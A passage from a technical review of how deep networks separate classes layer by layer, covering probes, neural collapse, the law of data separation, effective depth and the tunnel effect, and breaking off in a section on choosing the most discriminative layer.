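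The blocks of a residual network might keep refining one representation, or the representation might change fundamentally between stages. If it changes between stages, the probe's error should drop at the stage boundaries and stay nearly level within each stage. At the three boundaries, the error falls by 1 point, rises by 1 and falls by 10, while single blocks within a stage lower it by as much as 8 points. This looks more like gradual refinement. The 10-point drop is the largest in the table, but the number of inputs to the probe also doubles at that boundary.

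A small convolutional network for handwritten digits gave a similar curve. After training, the probes' error on test digits fell at every step except just before the activation function of the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly. Alain and Bengio see such curves as a sign that the representations are in some way "greedy", because nearly every layer makes the classes easier to separate immediately, whereas a network could have used its early layers for preparatory work that helps only later.

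### Flat stretches in the GDV

Schilling and colleagues think that some networks do use their early layers this way. They trained 15-layer fully connected networks on three datasets and calculated the GDV of the test images at every layer, with lower values meaning better separation. They divide the curves into an initial phase in which separation doesn't improve, a second in which the GDV falls rapidly, and a final phase in which it levels off or falls more slowly.

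| Dataset | Initial phase | Rapid fall | GDV at the end of the rapid fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 layers | 5 layers | about −0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 layers | 5 layers | about −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 layers | 5 layers | about −0.1 |

The initial phase is longer for harder datasets. In some networks the GDV rises during this phase, so the classes become less separated for a few layers. Schilling and colleagues call this rise an "energy barrier" and suggest that the early layers have to merge and recombine parts of the data before later layers can separate the classes.

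The flat stretch could also come from the GDV itself, which is sensitive to rotation and to uninformative units. An early layer could therefore make the classes easier to separate linearly while its GDV stays the same. Linear probes on the same layers would help distinguish the two explanations, but Schilling and colleagues did not fit any.

The gains on CIFAR-10 are also small. The GDV is about −0.03 for the raw pixels and only about −0.1 at the fifteenth layer. When Schilling and colleagues projected the representations onto a plane, the classes did not look noticeably better separated at the fifteenth layer than at the input.

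They then compared CIFAR-10 networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers. All the networks followed one curve, so the third layer had about the same GDV whether it was the last of 3 or an early one of 15. Since the initial phase lasts five layers, the 3-layer network must end before the rapid fall in GDV begins, and by this measure its last layer separates the classes hardly better than the pixels do.

Schilling and colleagues also calculated the GDV throughout a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same architecture that Alain and Bengio probed. The GDV dropped sharply at only one of the network's 175 layers (counting each operation as a layer), the fully connected layer near the end, and then rose at the softmax. The test photographs came from Caltech-101, whose classes differ from those the network had learned, so this result doesn't show that the two measures conflict.

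Class separation can also improve in a network trained without labels. A deep belief network learns to model the patterns in its input one layer at a time. In one trained on handwritten digits, the GDV fell for about 30 layers, then slowly rose. The digits 0, 1 and 6, which look quite different from one another, started better separated and improved faster than 4, 7 and 9. Some of the separation in any deep network may therefore come from groupings already present in the pictures.

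Labels affect where the separation happens. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) compares convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. With true labels, a statistic of class separation already changed significantly in the third and fourth convolutional layers. With random labels, the classes were still completely mixed when they reached the fully connected layers, which memorized the training images and separated them almost completely. An increase in class separation on training images, especially near the end of a network, can therefore be a sign of memorization.

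### Neural collapse and the layers before the last

The most regular patterns come from training examples. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* describes four properties that networks approach when training continues after they classify every training example correctly:

1. The representations of each class at the penultimate layer shrink towards their class mean.
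2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles that are as wide as possible.
3. The final classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The final classifier chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

The arrangement in the second property is a simplex equiangular tight frame. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is

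$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Two class means point in opposite directions, three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, about 109° apart. With ten classes, the angle is only about 96°, because ten directions cannot all be farther apart than that.

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for these properties in earlier layers. They found that within-class scatter shrank relative to between-class scatter deeper in a trained network. In the top layers, where between-class scatter dominated, the class means also lay in the directions that each layer's weights amplify most. This resembles the third property, with an ordinary hidden layer in place of the final classifier.

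Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured the first, second and fourth properties separately. They trained a six-layer fully connected network, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on five image datasets, using the squared difference between output and label as the loss instead of cross-entropy. They then passed all the training images through each trained network and measured the properties at each hidden layer they were studying.

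Parker and colleagues measured within-class variation as separation fuzziness divided by the number of classes. This measure fell steadily in the early layers and then levelled off, so the clusters hardly became tighter in the later layers relative to the distances between them. The angles between the class means kept approaching their ideal values through the full depth, so the clusters were still moving into a more even arrangement.

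To test the fourth property, they classified each representation by its nearest class mean and counted how often the result disagreed with the network's output. The disagreement also levelled off, but later than the within-class variation, probably because the growing angles were still helping to separate the classes. It reached zero well before the last layer for handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, but only in the final layers for CIFAR-100.

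CIFAR-100 was an exception in another way, because training did not significantly reduce its within-class variation and the curves were mostly noise. Parker and colleagues don't explain why. CIFAR-100 is harder than the other datasets and has many more classes. The measure itself may be partly responsible, since fuzziness can jump when class means nearly coincide in some direction. They also tested only training pictures and leave to future work whether the pattern holds for new ones.

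### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, propose that every layer reduces fuzziness by about the same factor. If $D_0$ is the fuzziness of the raw input and $D_l$ the fuzziness after layer $l$, then

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the network, the data and the training. With a factor of 0.6, a fuzziness of 10 falls to 6 after one layer, 3.6 after two and about 0.17 after eight. On a logarithmic scale, these values form a straight line.

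For the main experiments, He and Su trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers of 100 units each. They used 1,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures, 100 from each class, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They trained networks of each depth for 600 passes through the data with each of three versions of gradient descent. In all nine combinations of depth and version, the correlation between the logarithm of the fuzziness and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1. In one 20-layer network, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers.

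These correlations are weaker evidence for the law than they look. For each combination, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that fitted the law best. A correlation this close to −1 is also possible when some layers reduce the fuzziness much more than others. The second row below gives the example of an invented network whose layers alternately multiply the fuzziness by 0.5 and 0.72.

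| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor of 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.16 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Factors of 0.5 and 0.72 in turn | 10 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Every other layer in the second network contributes about twice as much as its neighbours on the logarithmic scale, yet the correlation is still −0.998. The experiments therefore support a steady decline, but they don't show that the layers contribute equally.

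The law appears only after some training. In an untrained network, fuzziness can even increase from layer to layer. Early in training, the first layers improve faster than the last ones, which then catch up. In a 20-layer network, the straight line had appeared by the 100th pass through the data, with a correlation of −0.996. The fuzziness of the last hidden layer did not settle until after 400 passes, so the law appears before neural collapse is complete.

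He and Su found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with unequal class sizes, and in the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG-13, though it was slightly clearer in fully connected networks. There are also several exceptions:

- Residual networks do not follow the law layer by layer. Shallow ones do if each block counts as a single step, and so does DenseNet-161, another network with skip connections.
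- In ResNet-18, the pattern is weaker even when measured by block.
- The law disappears without batch normalization, an operation that rescales each unit's activations using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples.
- It does not seem to hold for the language model BERT. He and Su suggest that BERT's layers may learn features of single tokens, while the labels in their test apply to whole sentences.

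Adding layers does not always improve the final separation, because $\rho$ can move closer to 1 as a network gets deeper. On Fashion-MNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer ones. The best depth in He and Su's tests was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. Networks with only 20 units per layer separated the classes poorly, but beyond a certain width, adding more units helped little.

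He and Su also give a mathematical reason for preferring layers that reduce the fuzziness by equal factors. Suppose two layers each multiply the fuzziness by 0.6, for a total factor of 0.36. If a disturbance of the weights raises both factors by 0.01, the total rises by 0.0121. Factors of 0.9 and 0.4 also multiply to 0.36, but the same disturbance raises that total by 0.0131. For a given total, equal factors minimize the change if every factor shifts by the same small amount. He and Su admit that real disturbances are unlikely to be this uniform.

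He and Su's evidence that following the law improves accuracy on new pictures is weak. They compared two networks with about the same training loss and training accuracy, one of which did not follow the law because they had frozen part of the network during training. The network that followed the law classified 23.85% of test pictures correctly, and the other classified 19.67%. Both figures are low, and freezing part of a network could reduce its accuracy for other reasons. He and Su also observed networks that performed well on test data without following the law.

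They also argue that, because each layer makes only a small contribution, a few neurons in one layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, so explanations should consider all the layers together. The law gives little support for considering all the layers when an explanation compares whole representations, because a late layer's representation already contains the combined effect of all the layers before it, however equal their contributions.

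### Proofs for linear networks

Nobody has yet proved the law for the networks in which He and Su observed it. The existing proofs cover deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and are much easier to analyze mathematically. Such a network is equivalent to a single matrix, but its representations can still change from layer to layer.

Yaras and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain conditions on the weights, the trace ratio (total within-class scatter divided by total between-class scatter) shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer. Wang and colleagues then proved both an upper and a lower limit for this factor under somewhat looser conditions. Their theorem requires the following:

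- Every class has the same number of training examples, $n$.
- Each example has at least as many values as there are training examples in total, and any two examples are nearly at right angles to each other.
- The network reproduces the labels exactly, using the smallest overall matrix that can do so.
- The weights are balanced, meaning that successive layers amplify the class information by nearly equal amounts.
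- In nearly all other directions, every layer multiplies the representation by about the same small number, $\varepsilon$.

The result follows from comparing two kinds of direction. Across the whole network, the class information has to grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ to reach the labels. With $L$ balanced layers, each one contributes a factor of $n^{1/(2L)}$. Differences between examples of the same class lie mostly in the other directions, where each layer multiplies them by $\varepsilon$. Scatter is a squared quantity, so each layer multiplies the trace ratio by roughly

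$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}}$$

With ten classes of 100 examples, five layers and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the factor is 0.09/2.51, or about 0.036. If the examples are exactly at right angles to each other, the trace ratio falls from 110 at the input to about 3.9 after one layer, 0.14 after two and 0.0002 after four.

The small number $\varepsilon$ is set by the size of the initial weights. Wang and colleagues show that, for an idealized dataset and infinitely small training steps, gradient descent strengthens the weights only in directions linked to the classes and leaves all others at their initial size. In this theory, a network compresses the differences within a class because its initial weights were small.

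The condition on the examples is so strict that CIFAR-10 doesn't meet it: its 50,000 training pictures have 3,072 values each, which is far too few. Examples at right angles also start with no class structure, since two sneakers are as different from each other as a sneaker and a coat. The starting ratio of 110 is what one would expect after shuffling the labels. The conditions don't require meaningful labels, so the theorem also applies to a network that has memorized random ones, and it doesn't cover new examples.

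Wang and colleagues also studied the angles between class means, using one minus the largest cosine between any two of them. They describe this measure as growing linearly with depth, but they prove only that it stays above a lower bound that grows linearly. In their simulations, the measure itself grew linearly, exactly in linear networks and approximately in nonlinear ones. These simulations used only 30 artificial examples in three classes.

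Two eight-layer networks were trained on CIFAR-10 to connect the theory to ordinary networks. One had activation functions throughout, and the other had them only in its first three layers. In both, the early layers made the training images almost perfectly linearly separable, and the later layers then drew the images in each class closer together and moved the class means apart. The second network's linear layers did this about as well as the corresponding nonlinear layers in the first. In a separate experiment, adding linear layers to a small nonlinear network improved its test accuracy. The theory may therefore describe what later layers do once earlier ones have made the classes separable.

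The proofs do not explain He and Su's law, because the law uses a different measure. In the earlier comparison of measures, layer A had a trace ratio of 9.04 and a fuzziness of 0.04, since almost all its scatter ran parallel to the class boundary. A linear layer that multiplies the vertical coordinate by 0.1 lowers the trace ratio to 0.13, but the fuzziness remains 0.04 and the best linear classifier makes as many errors as before. He and Su point out that linear layers leave fuzziness roughly unchanged, so a steady fall in fuzziness must depend on the activation functions, which the proofs leave out.

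### Depth relative to width

Wang and colleagues assume that the trained weights have certain properties. In *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive the rate of compression from the data, the size of the network and the typical size of its initial weights. They treat training statistically, starting with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution and calculating the most probable inner products between the training examples' representations at each layer, given the labels.

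To solve the equations exactly, they assume an exchangeable input. All examples have the same length, any two from the same class have the same inner product, and any two from different classes share another. For a linear network, each layer then multiplies the trace ratio by the same factor. Let $C_0$ be the ratio at the input, $C_L$ the ratio after $L$ hidden layers, $M$ the number of units per layer and $K$ the number of classes. For wide networks,

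$$\frac{C_L}{C_0} \approx \exp\!\left[-W_0\!\left(a\,\tau\, e^{K\tau}\right)\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{L}{M}$$

The constant $a$ depends on the number of examples per class, the differences between the classes in the input and the scale of the random weights. The Lambert function $W_0$ gives the number $w$ for which $we^w$ equals the value in the brackets. With $a$ fixed, depth and width matter only through their ratio $\tau$.

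Suppose there are five classes and $a = 20$. A network with 16 layers of 256 units each reduces the trace ratio to about 46% of its initial value. Doubling the width to 512 units means the ratio falls only to 63%. Doubling the depth as well, to 32 layers, brings it back to 46%.

Gawade and colleagues tested the formula on networks they trained by gradient descent with added random noise. In networks with 16 layers of 256 units, trained on four artificial classes, the trace ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first few layers and then fell by the predicted factor. They also tested an approximate version of the theory on a nonlinear network with three hidden layers. Its prediction was most accurate at the first hidden layer, and the deeper layers collapsed more strongly than predicted.

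The law also cannot describe how the class means reach equal lengths and ideal angles, because they already have these in the exchangeable input, before the first layer. In the networks that Parker and colleagues trained, it was the angles that kept changing through the later layers.

### Why the curves disagree

The results come from quite different conditions.

| Result | Architecture | Data | Training |
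|---|---|---|---|
| Probe error falls at nearly every block (Alain and Bengio) | ResNet-50 | Held-out photographs | Ordinary training on ImageNet |
| GDV can stay flat before it falls (Schilling and colleagues) | Fully connected, 15 layers | Test pictures; flat phase on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 only | Ordinary backpropagation |
| Within-class variation levels off while angles keep growing (Parker and colleagues) | Fully connected, VGG-11, ResNet-18 | Training pictures; CIFAR-100 is an exception | Squared error, continued past zero training error |
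| Fuzziness falls by a constant factor (He and Su) | Fully connected, AlexNet, VGG-13; shallow residual networks by block | Training pictures, usually only 1,000 | Long training with batch normalization; learning rate chosen for the best fit |
| Trace ratio falls by a constant factor (Wang and colleagues) | Linear | Training examples nearly at right angles | Smallest exact solution with balanced weights |
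| Compression depends on depth divided by width (Gawade and colleagues) | Linear and wide | Exchangeable training examples | Statistical model of training |

Parker and colleagues and He and Su both measured fuzziness on training pictures, so their results are the easiest to compare. Part of the conflict may come from the scale used to plot fuzziness. If each of eight layers reduces fuzziness by 40%, it falls from 10 to 0.17, and the first three layers account for 80% of the total drop. On an ordinary scale, this looks like a steep fall followed by a plateau. A plateau on a logarithmic scale would contradict the law. Parker and colleagues also measured ResNet-18 after every convolutional layer, whereas He and Su found that residual networks follow the law only when measured by block.

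The results for CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile. Schilling and colleagues found five layers without progress in class separation in fully connected networks, while He and Su found steady progress from the first layer in similar networks. The two groups used different measures, and one used test pictures while the other used training pictures. Schilling and colleagues also found the same GDV at a given layer in networks of every depth, but in He and Su's networks the factor per layer changes with the network's depth. Nobody in these studies calculated both measures on the same networks, so it isn't clear which of the differences matters most.

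Other evidence also suggests that equal contributions from the layers are a special case. In the vision transformer that Wei and colleagues examined, the first block's activation function alone made most of the classes separable. *Spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* may explain such differences through two quantities, the noise in a network's training and how nonlinear the network is. Depending on their combination, the layers reduce the ratio of within-class to between-class variance evenly, or the early or late layers reduce it more. A straight line on the logarithmic scale would then be one possible outcome of training, and a different learning rate or activation function could bend it either way.

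## Layers after the classes are already separated

A network often has more layers than it needs to separate its training classes. In experiments with small pictures, the surplus layers mainly pull the examples of each class closer together. This has little effect on accuracy in the original task, but it makes the representations less useful for other tasks. Networks trained on larger and more varied photographs show the effect weakly or not at all.

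### Effective depth

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, define how many layers a trained network needs. They apply the nearest-class-centre classifier at every layer $i$ and record its training error $\mathrm{err}_i$, the share of training examples that it assigns to the wrong class. For a network with $L$ hidden layers and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the effective depth is

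$$d_\varepsilon = \min\{\,i \le L : \mathrm{err}_i \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

or $L$ if no layer meets the tolerance. Suppose the errors at six successive layers are 40%, 22%, 9%, 3%, 0.8% and 0.1%. The effective depth is 4 with a tolerance of 5%, and 5 with a tolerance of 1%.

Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10. In networks with eight or more hidden layers, the nearest-class-centre classifier correctly classified nearly 100% of the training pictures from the eighth layer on. They describe these networks as "effectively of depth 7", but the definition gives 8 if the eighth layer is the first to pass. The depths in their other examples are also one lower than the layer numbers in the text, so they may count the layers differently.

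Adding more layers barely changed the effective depth, and the same was true on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Galanti and colleagues therefore propose that each dataset has a minimum depth, and that any deeper network of the same kind separates the classes at about that layer. They base this on observation and do not prove it.

He and Su's law, under which every layer contributes to separation, can still hold when the error reaches zero before the last layer, because the fuzziness can keep falling in the later layers.

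### Corrupted labels

Effective depth increases when the labels are harder to fit. Galanti and colleagues trained ten-layer networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing between 10% and 75% of the training labels with random ones. The penultimate layer still separated the training images by their labels, including the wrong ones. But the sixth layer's nearest-class-centre accuracy, which exceeded 98% with clean labels, fell below 98% when 10% or 25% of the labels were corrupted. In a narrower network for MNIST, corrupting only 2% of the labels raised the effective depth from 5 to 10 at a tolerance of 1%.

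The depth at which the classes become separated may therefore help distinguish learning from memorization. Galanti and colleagues use this depth to estimate the test error. They guess an error rate, mislabel that share of a second set of pictures, and find how many layers a network needs to fit both sets. If it needs more layers than the effective depth of the trained network, the test error is probably no higher than the guess.

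The resulting upper limits on the error were 10% for MNIST (actual error about 0.75%), 20% for Fashion-MNIST (about 10%) and 53–66% for CIFAR-10 (about 27%). These limits are loose, but the older ones in the same comparison all exceeded 3,900, on a scale where 1 means that every answer is wrong. The method also assumes that a network's mistakes are spread evenly across pictures and classes, although real networks confuse some pairs of classes more than others.

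In the same experiments, nearest-class-centre classifiers on intermediate layers tended to be less affected by the corrupted labels than the full network was. Galanti and colleagues mention this only in passing, with plots but no numbers. A plausible explanation is that averaging dilutes the wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are random, each class mean at a given layer moves about a tenth of the way towards the overall mean. When the class means are equally far from the overall mean, the boundaries between them don't move. The full network, however, has to classify a sneaker as a coat if the training data label it that way.

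### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found a similar division with linear probes. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger set of small pictures in ten classes. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. They call the remaining layers the tunnel, which begins where a probe reaches 95% (or, more strictly, 98%) of the network's final accuracy.

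| Network | Dataset | Start of tunnel, 95% threshold | Start of tunnel, 98% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | Layer 17 | Layer 17 |

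More than half of VGG-19's layers lie in the tunnel. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the choice of threshold moves the tunnel's start by nine layers, so that network has no sharp boundary. The tunnel may also matter more than the 95% threshold suggests. If a network's final accuracy is 94%, a probe meets the threshold at 89.3%, with almost twice as many errors as the full network.

In fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of total depth, much as Galanti and colleagues found for effective depth. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, while the number of training images had little effect on tunnel length.

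To measure compression, Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which a layer's representations vary appreciably, using a cutoff of one thousandth of the largest value. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, this number fell to about ten, the number of classes. Examples of the same class moved closer together, and the class means moved apart. Much of the fall in the number of directions happened within the first 75 training steps.

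To test whether the compressed representations suit other tasks, they fitted new linear probes to each layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used them to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. Probes were usually most accurate on the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy fell through the tunnel along with the number of directions. In a test on several other datasets, the decline was smallest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

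### Larger pictures and more classes

All the images in these experiments were 32 × 32 pixels. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the tunnel effect also occurs with larger images. They trained 64 networks, including vision transformers, mostly on 100 ImageNet classes at resolutions from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224. They fitted probes to every layer for eight other datasets and calculated how much of the best layer's accuracy remained at the penultimate layer. For example, if the best layer reaches 60% and the penultimate layer 45%, the network retains 75%.

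On average across the eight datasets, 39 networks retained less than 80%, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Another 13 had a medium tunnel, 8 a weak one and 4 essentially none. Several changes to the training or the architecture made a clear difference:

| Change | Accuracy retained before | Accuracy retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to the training pictures | 64% | 78% |
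| Using an 11-layer VGG instead of a 17-layer one | 69% | 89% |
| Removing pooling from the first two stages of a VGG | 65% | 84% |

The number of training classes had the largest effect on the accuracy retained. With the total fixed at 10,000 pictures, networks trained on 100 classes had much weaker tunnels than those trained on 10. This may be because fully collapsed representations of 10 classes vary in at most 9 directions, while those of 100 classes can vary in up to 99, some of which may be useful for other tasks.

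Most of the eight pretrained ImageNet networks that Harun and colleagues tested had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had only a weak one. A different method also suggests that networks trained on ImageNet have few surplus layers. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, looked for clusters of representations in ResNet-152. Animals and objects formed separate clusters at layer 97, but clusters for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. In a vision transformer, clusters appeared more gradually and were already present in the middle of the network.

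Harun and colleagues also found that transfer can start to decline before the training classes are well separated. In a 17-layer VGG trained on 32 × 32 pictures, accuracy on other datasets fell from layer 9 onwards, but the probe for the training classes reached 95% of the final accuracy only at layer 14. Between those layers, separation of the training classes was still improving while transfer to other datasets got worse, so the network did not divide neatly into an extractor and a tunnel.

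The two groups also disagree about whether tunnel layers are specific to a task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the network after each task. Replacing the first version's tunnel with the second version's barely changed accuracy on the first task, from 92.0% to 92.5%. When Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 on two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 64% to 38% for small images and from 74% to 54% for large ones. The experiments differ in architecture, data and number of classes, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Masarczyk and colleagues also found that exchanging tunnels reduced accuracy when the two tasks had different numbers of classes.

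Earlier layers can also work better when the classes stay the same but the pictures change. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted probes to labelled examples from the changed data. In ResNets, the best intermediate layer beat the last hidden layer by 6.3 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, and by 16.8 on coloured digits where the link between colour and label had changed. In vision transformers, the difference ranged from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 0.2.

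The choice is more complicated in transformers because each layer contains several operations. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested 15 vision models on 18 datasets. Probes most often worked best in the final layer, but usually not at its output. In 65% of the 270 model-dataset pairs, the best place was just after the activation function in the feedforward part of a layer, and in only 6% it was at a layer's output. Representations inside the feedforward part are generally wider than the layer's output, so the probe's larger number of inputs could explain some of this advantage.

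The best layer was earlier in the network when pictures were more severely corrupted. Intermediate layers also performed better than the last one on drawings from the Quickdraw dataset. The late layers of large vision models trained on varied data can therefore be less useful than intermediate ones for unfamiliar pictures, although the final layer is most often the best.

### Class separation and transfer

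Depth, the number of directions and class separation all change together along the tunnel, so the tunnel experiments don't show that stronger separation itself makes representations less useful elsewhere. Changing the training loss is a more direct test, since the architecture and data can stay the same. In *Why do better loss functions lead to less transferable features?* (2021), Simon Kornblith and colleagues found that losses that separated the training classes more strongly produced features that transferred less well. *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* (2022), which Masarczyk and colleagues cite to support their results, also found poorer transfer when representations varied less within each class.

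In the toy layer of coloured shapes, for example, setting the vertical coordinate to zero would remove all scatter within each shape class, but it would also make it impossible to sort the pictures by colour.

Drawing the representations of each class closer together may still help a classifier recognize new pictures of the same classes. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* tests a loss that adds a penalty for the squared distance between each representation and its class mean, from a chosen layer onwards. Final test accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.7% on STL-10, but only from 99.61% to 99.69% on MNIST. The paper also applies the loss to language tasks, but with settings chosen on the test data, which could exaggerate any gains.

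### Removing or fixing late layers

Late layers can increase the margin, the distance between an example and the nearest class boundary. Suppose two class means are 2 units apart, with the boundary halfway between them, and the example farthest from its class mean lies 0.9 from it, towards the boundary. Its margin is 0.1. If the next layer halves each example's distance from its class mean and leaves the means in place, the margin grows to 0.55. Accuracy is 100% at both layers, but a disturbance of 0.2 could cause an error only at the earlier one. However, a late layer that only tightens the clusters can't correct an example that is already on the wrong side of the boundary.

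Late layers can also make predictions more confident. Doubling the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 from the earlier example raises the probability of chicken from 0.69 to 0.90 without changing the predicted class. This improves calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, only if the network is right about 90% of the time in such cases. The tunnel experiments measured accuracy and the arrangement of representations, so they don't show whether late layers improve calibration.

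Whether a network can do without its late layers depends on how one removes them. Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, and these did about as well as the original unless they were shorter than its extractor. But when they reset the tunnel layers of a trained network to their initial random weights, accuracy fell considerably, although training had changed those weights relatively little. A shorter network learns a final classifier that suits its own last hidden layer, while the reset network's classifier is still fitted to the output of the trained tunnel.

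Another option is to remove the last layers of a trained network and fit a new classifier to the output of the remaining layers. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) tests this on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 and a vision transformer, each divided into five parts. Accuracy was typically highest with the last one or two parts removed. The transformer's last part was its linear classifier, so some of its improvement may come from fitting the new classifier to a hidden layer instead of the logits.

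One can also keep the late layers without training them. *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, 2024) gave them fixed weights based on the simplex frame toward which class means converge in neural collapse. The main test, on Fashion-MNIST, used a five-layer fully connected network with an effective depth of 4.

| Layers with fixed weights | Trainable weights | Best training accuracy | Best test accuracy |
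|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152,586 | 98.02% | 89.58% |
| Last one | 151,306 | 98.13% | 89.44% |
| Last two | 134,922 | 97.59% | 89.20% |
| Last three | 118,538 | 96.87% | 88.50% |

Fixing one layer had almost no effect on test accuracy, while fixing three lowered it by about one percentage point. With two or three fixed layers, the last trainable layer separated the classes well early in training and much less well later, though the network's accuracy hardly fell. In another version, Liu fixed each layer once its nearest-class-centre error fell below 10%, and test accuracy was 89.38%.

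Liu doesn't specify how a frame for ten classes fills a hidden layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. If the frame has 128 vectors, Liu's formula gives a layer that subtracts the average activation from every activation and scales the result up by 0.4%. Such a layer would pass its input almost unchanged to the normalization and activation function that follow, so fixing its weights this way would be much like removing it.

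Liu also fixed all the feedforward layers of a three-block vision transformer, along with its final classifier. This cut the trainable weights from 9.5 million to 3.2 million and lowered test accuracy only from 89.80% to 89.78%. Yet the transformers in these tests had no surplus depth by Galanti and colleagues' definition, because their effective depth was always one more than the number of blocks. The attention layers remained trainable and may have compensated for the fixed ones. Fixing a layer can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged even when the classes are not yet separated before it.

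## How to choose the most discriminative layer

Which layer separates the classes best depends on the classes, the measure of separation and how small a difference between layers must be to ignore. For the classes that a network was trained to predict, it is usually the last hidden layer, though an earlier one may do almost as well. For other labels, it is often a middle layer. The most reliable way to find it is to measure separation at every layer on labelled examples held out from training.

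### A procedure for comparing layers

1. State the purpose and the labels. Someone who wants to retrieve similar examples needs a layer whose distances reflect the classes. Someone who wants to train a new classifier needs a layer on which that classifier is accurate.
2. Collect labelled examples that played no part in training the network. Divide them into three parts: one for fitting classifiers, one for comparing layers and one to set aside.
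3. Record every layer's activations and pool them in the same way, for example by averaging each feature map over its height and width.
4. Score each layer with one fitted classifier, such as a linear probe, and one scatter measure, such as separation fuzziness.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several random divisions of the first two parts, and average the scores.
6. Take either the best layer or the earliest one within a tolerance fixed in advance.
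7. Test the chosen layer once on the part set aside, next to the last hidden layer, and report that result.

The choice of labels can determine which layer scores best before anything is measured. To explain a network's decisions, one could use its own predictions as labels instead of the true classes. No earlier layer can then beat the penultimate layer on a linear probe, because the network's final linear classifier already reproduces those predictions perfectly from the penultimate layer.

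How activations are pooled across tokens can matter as much as the layer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a language model's activations to detect false answers. Such classifiers usually read the activations at the last token of the response. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept writing after it had answered, so its last token could belong to a repetition or an irrelevant remark. On trivia questions, reading the activations at the end of the first sentence instead raised the ratio of between-class to within-class variance from 0.0013 to 0.0185.

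The fitted classifier, or probe, and the scatter measure in step 4 can give different best layers, because a probe can ignore scatter parallel to the class boundary. The probe is the better guide if the layer will be used to train a classifier, and the scatter measure is better if the layer will be used to compare examples by distance.

### Best layer or earliest good layer

Two hypothetical eight-layer networks show how much step 6 matters. The probe's error falls steadily in one, but falls quickly and then levels off in the other.

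| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, steady network | 40% | 34% | 29% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| Error, levelling network | 40% | 22% | 13% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

| Rule | Steady network | Levelling network |
|---|---|---|
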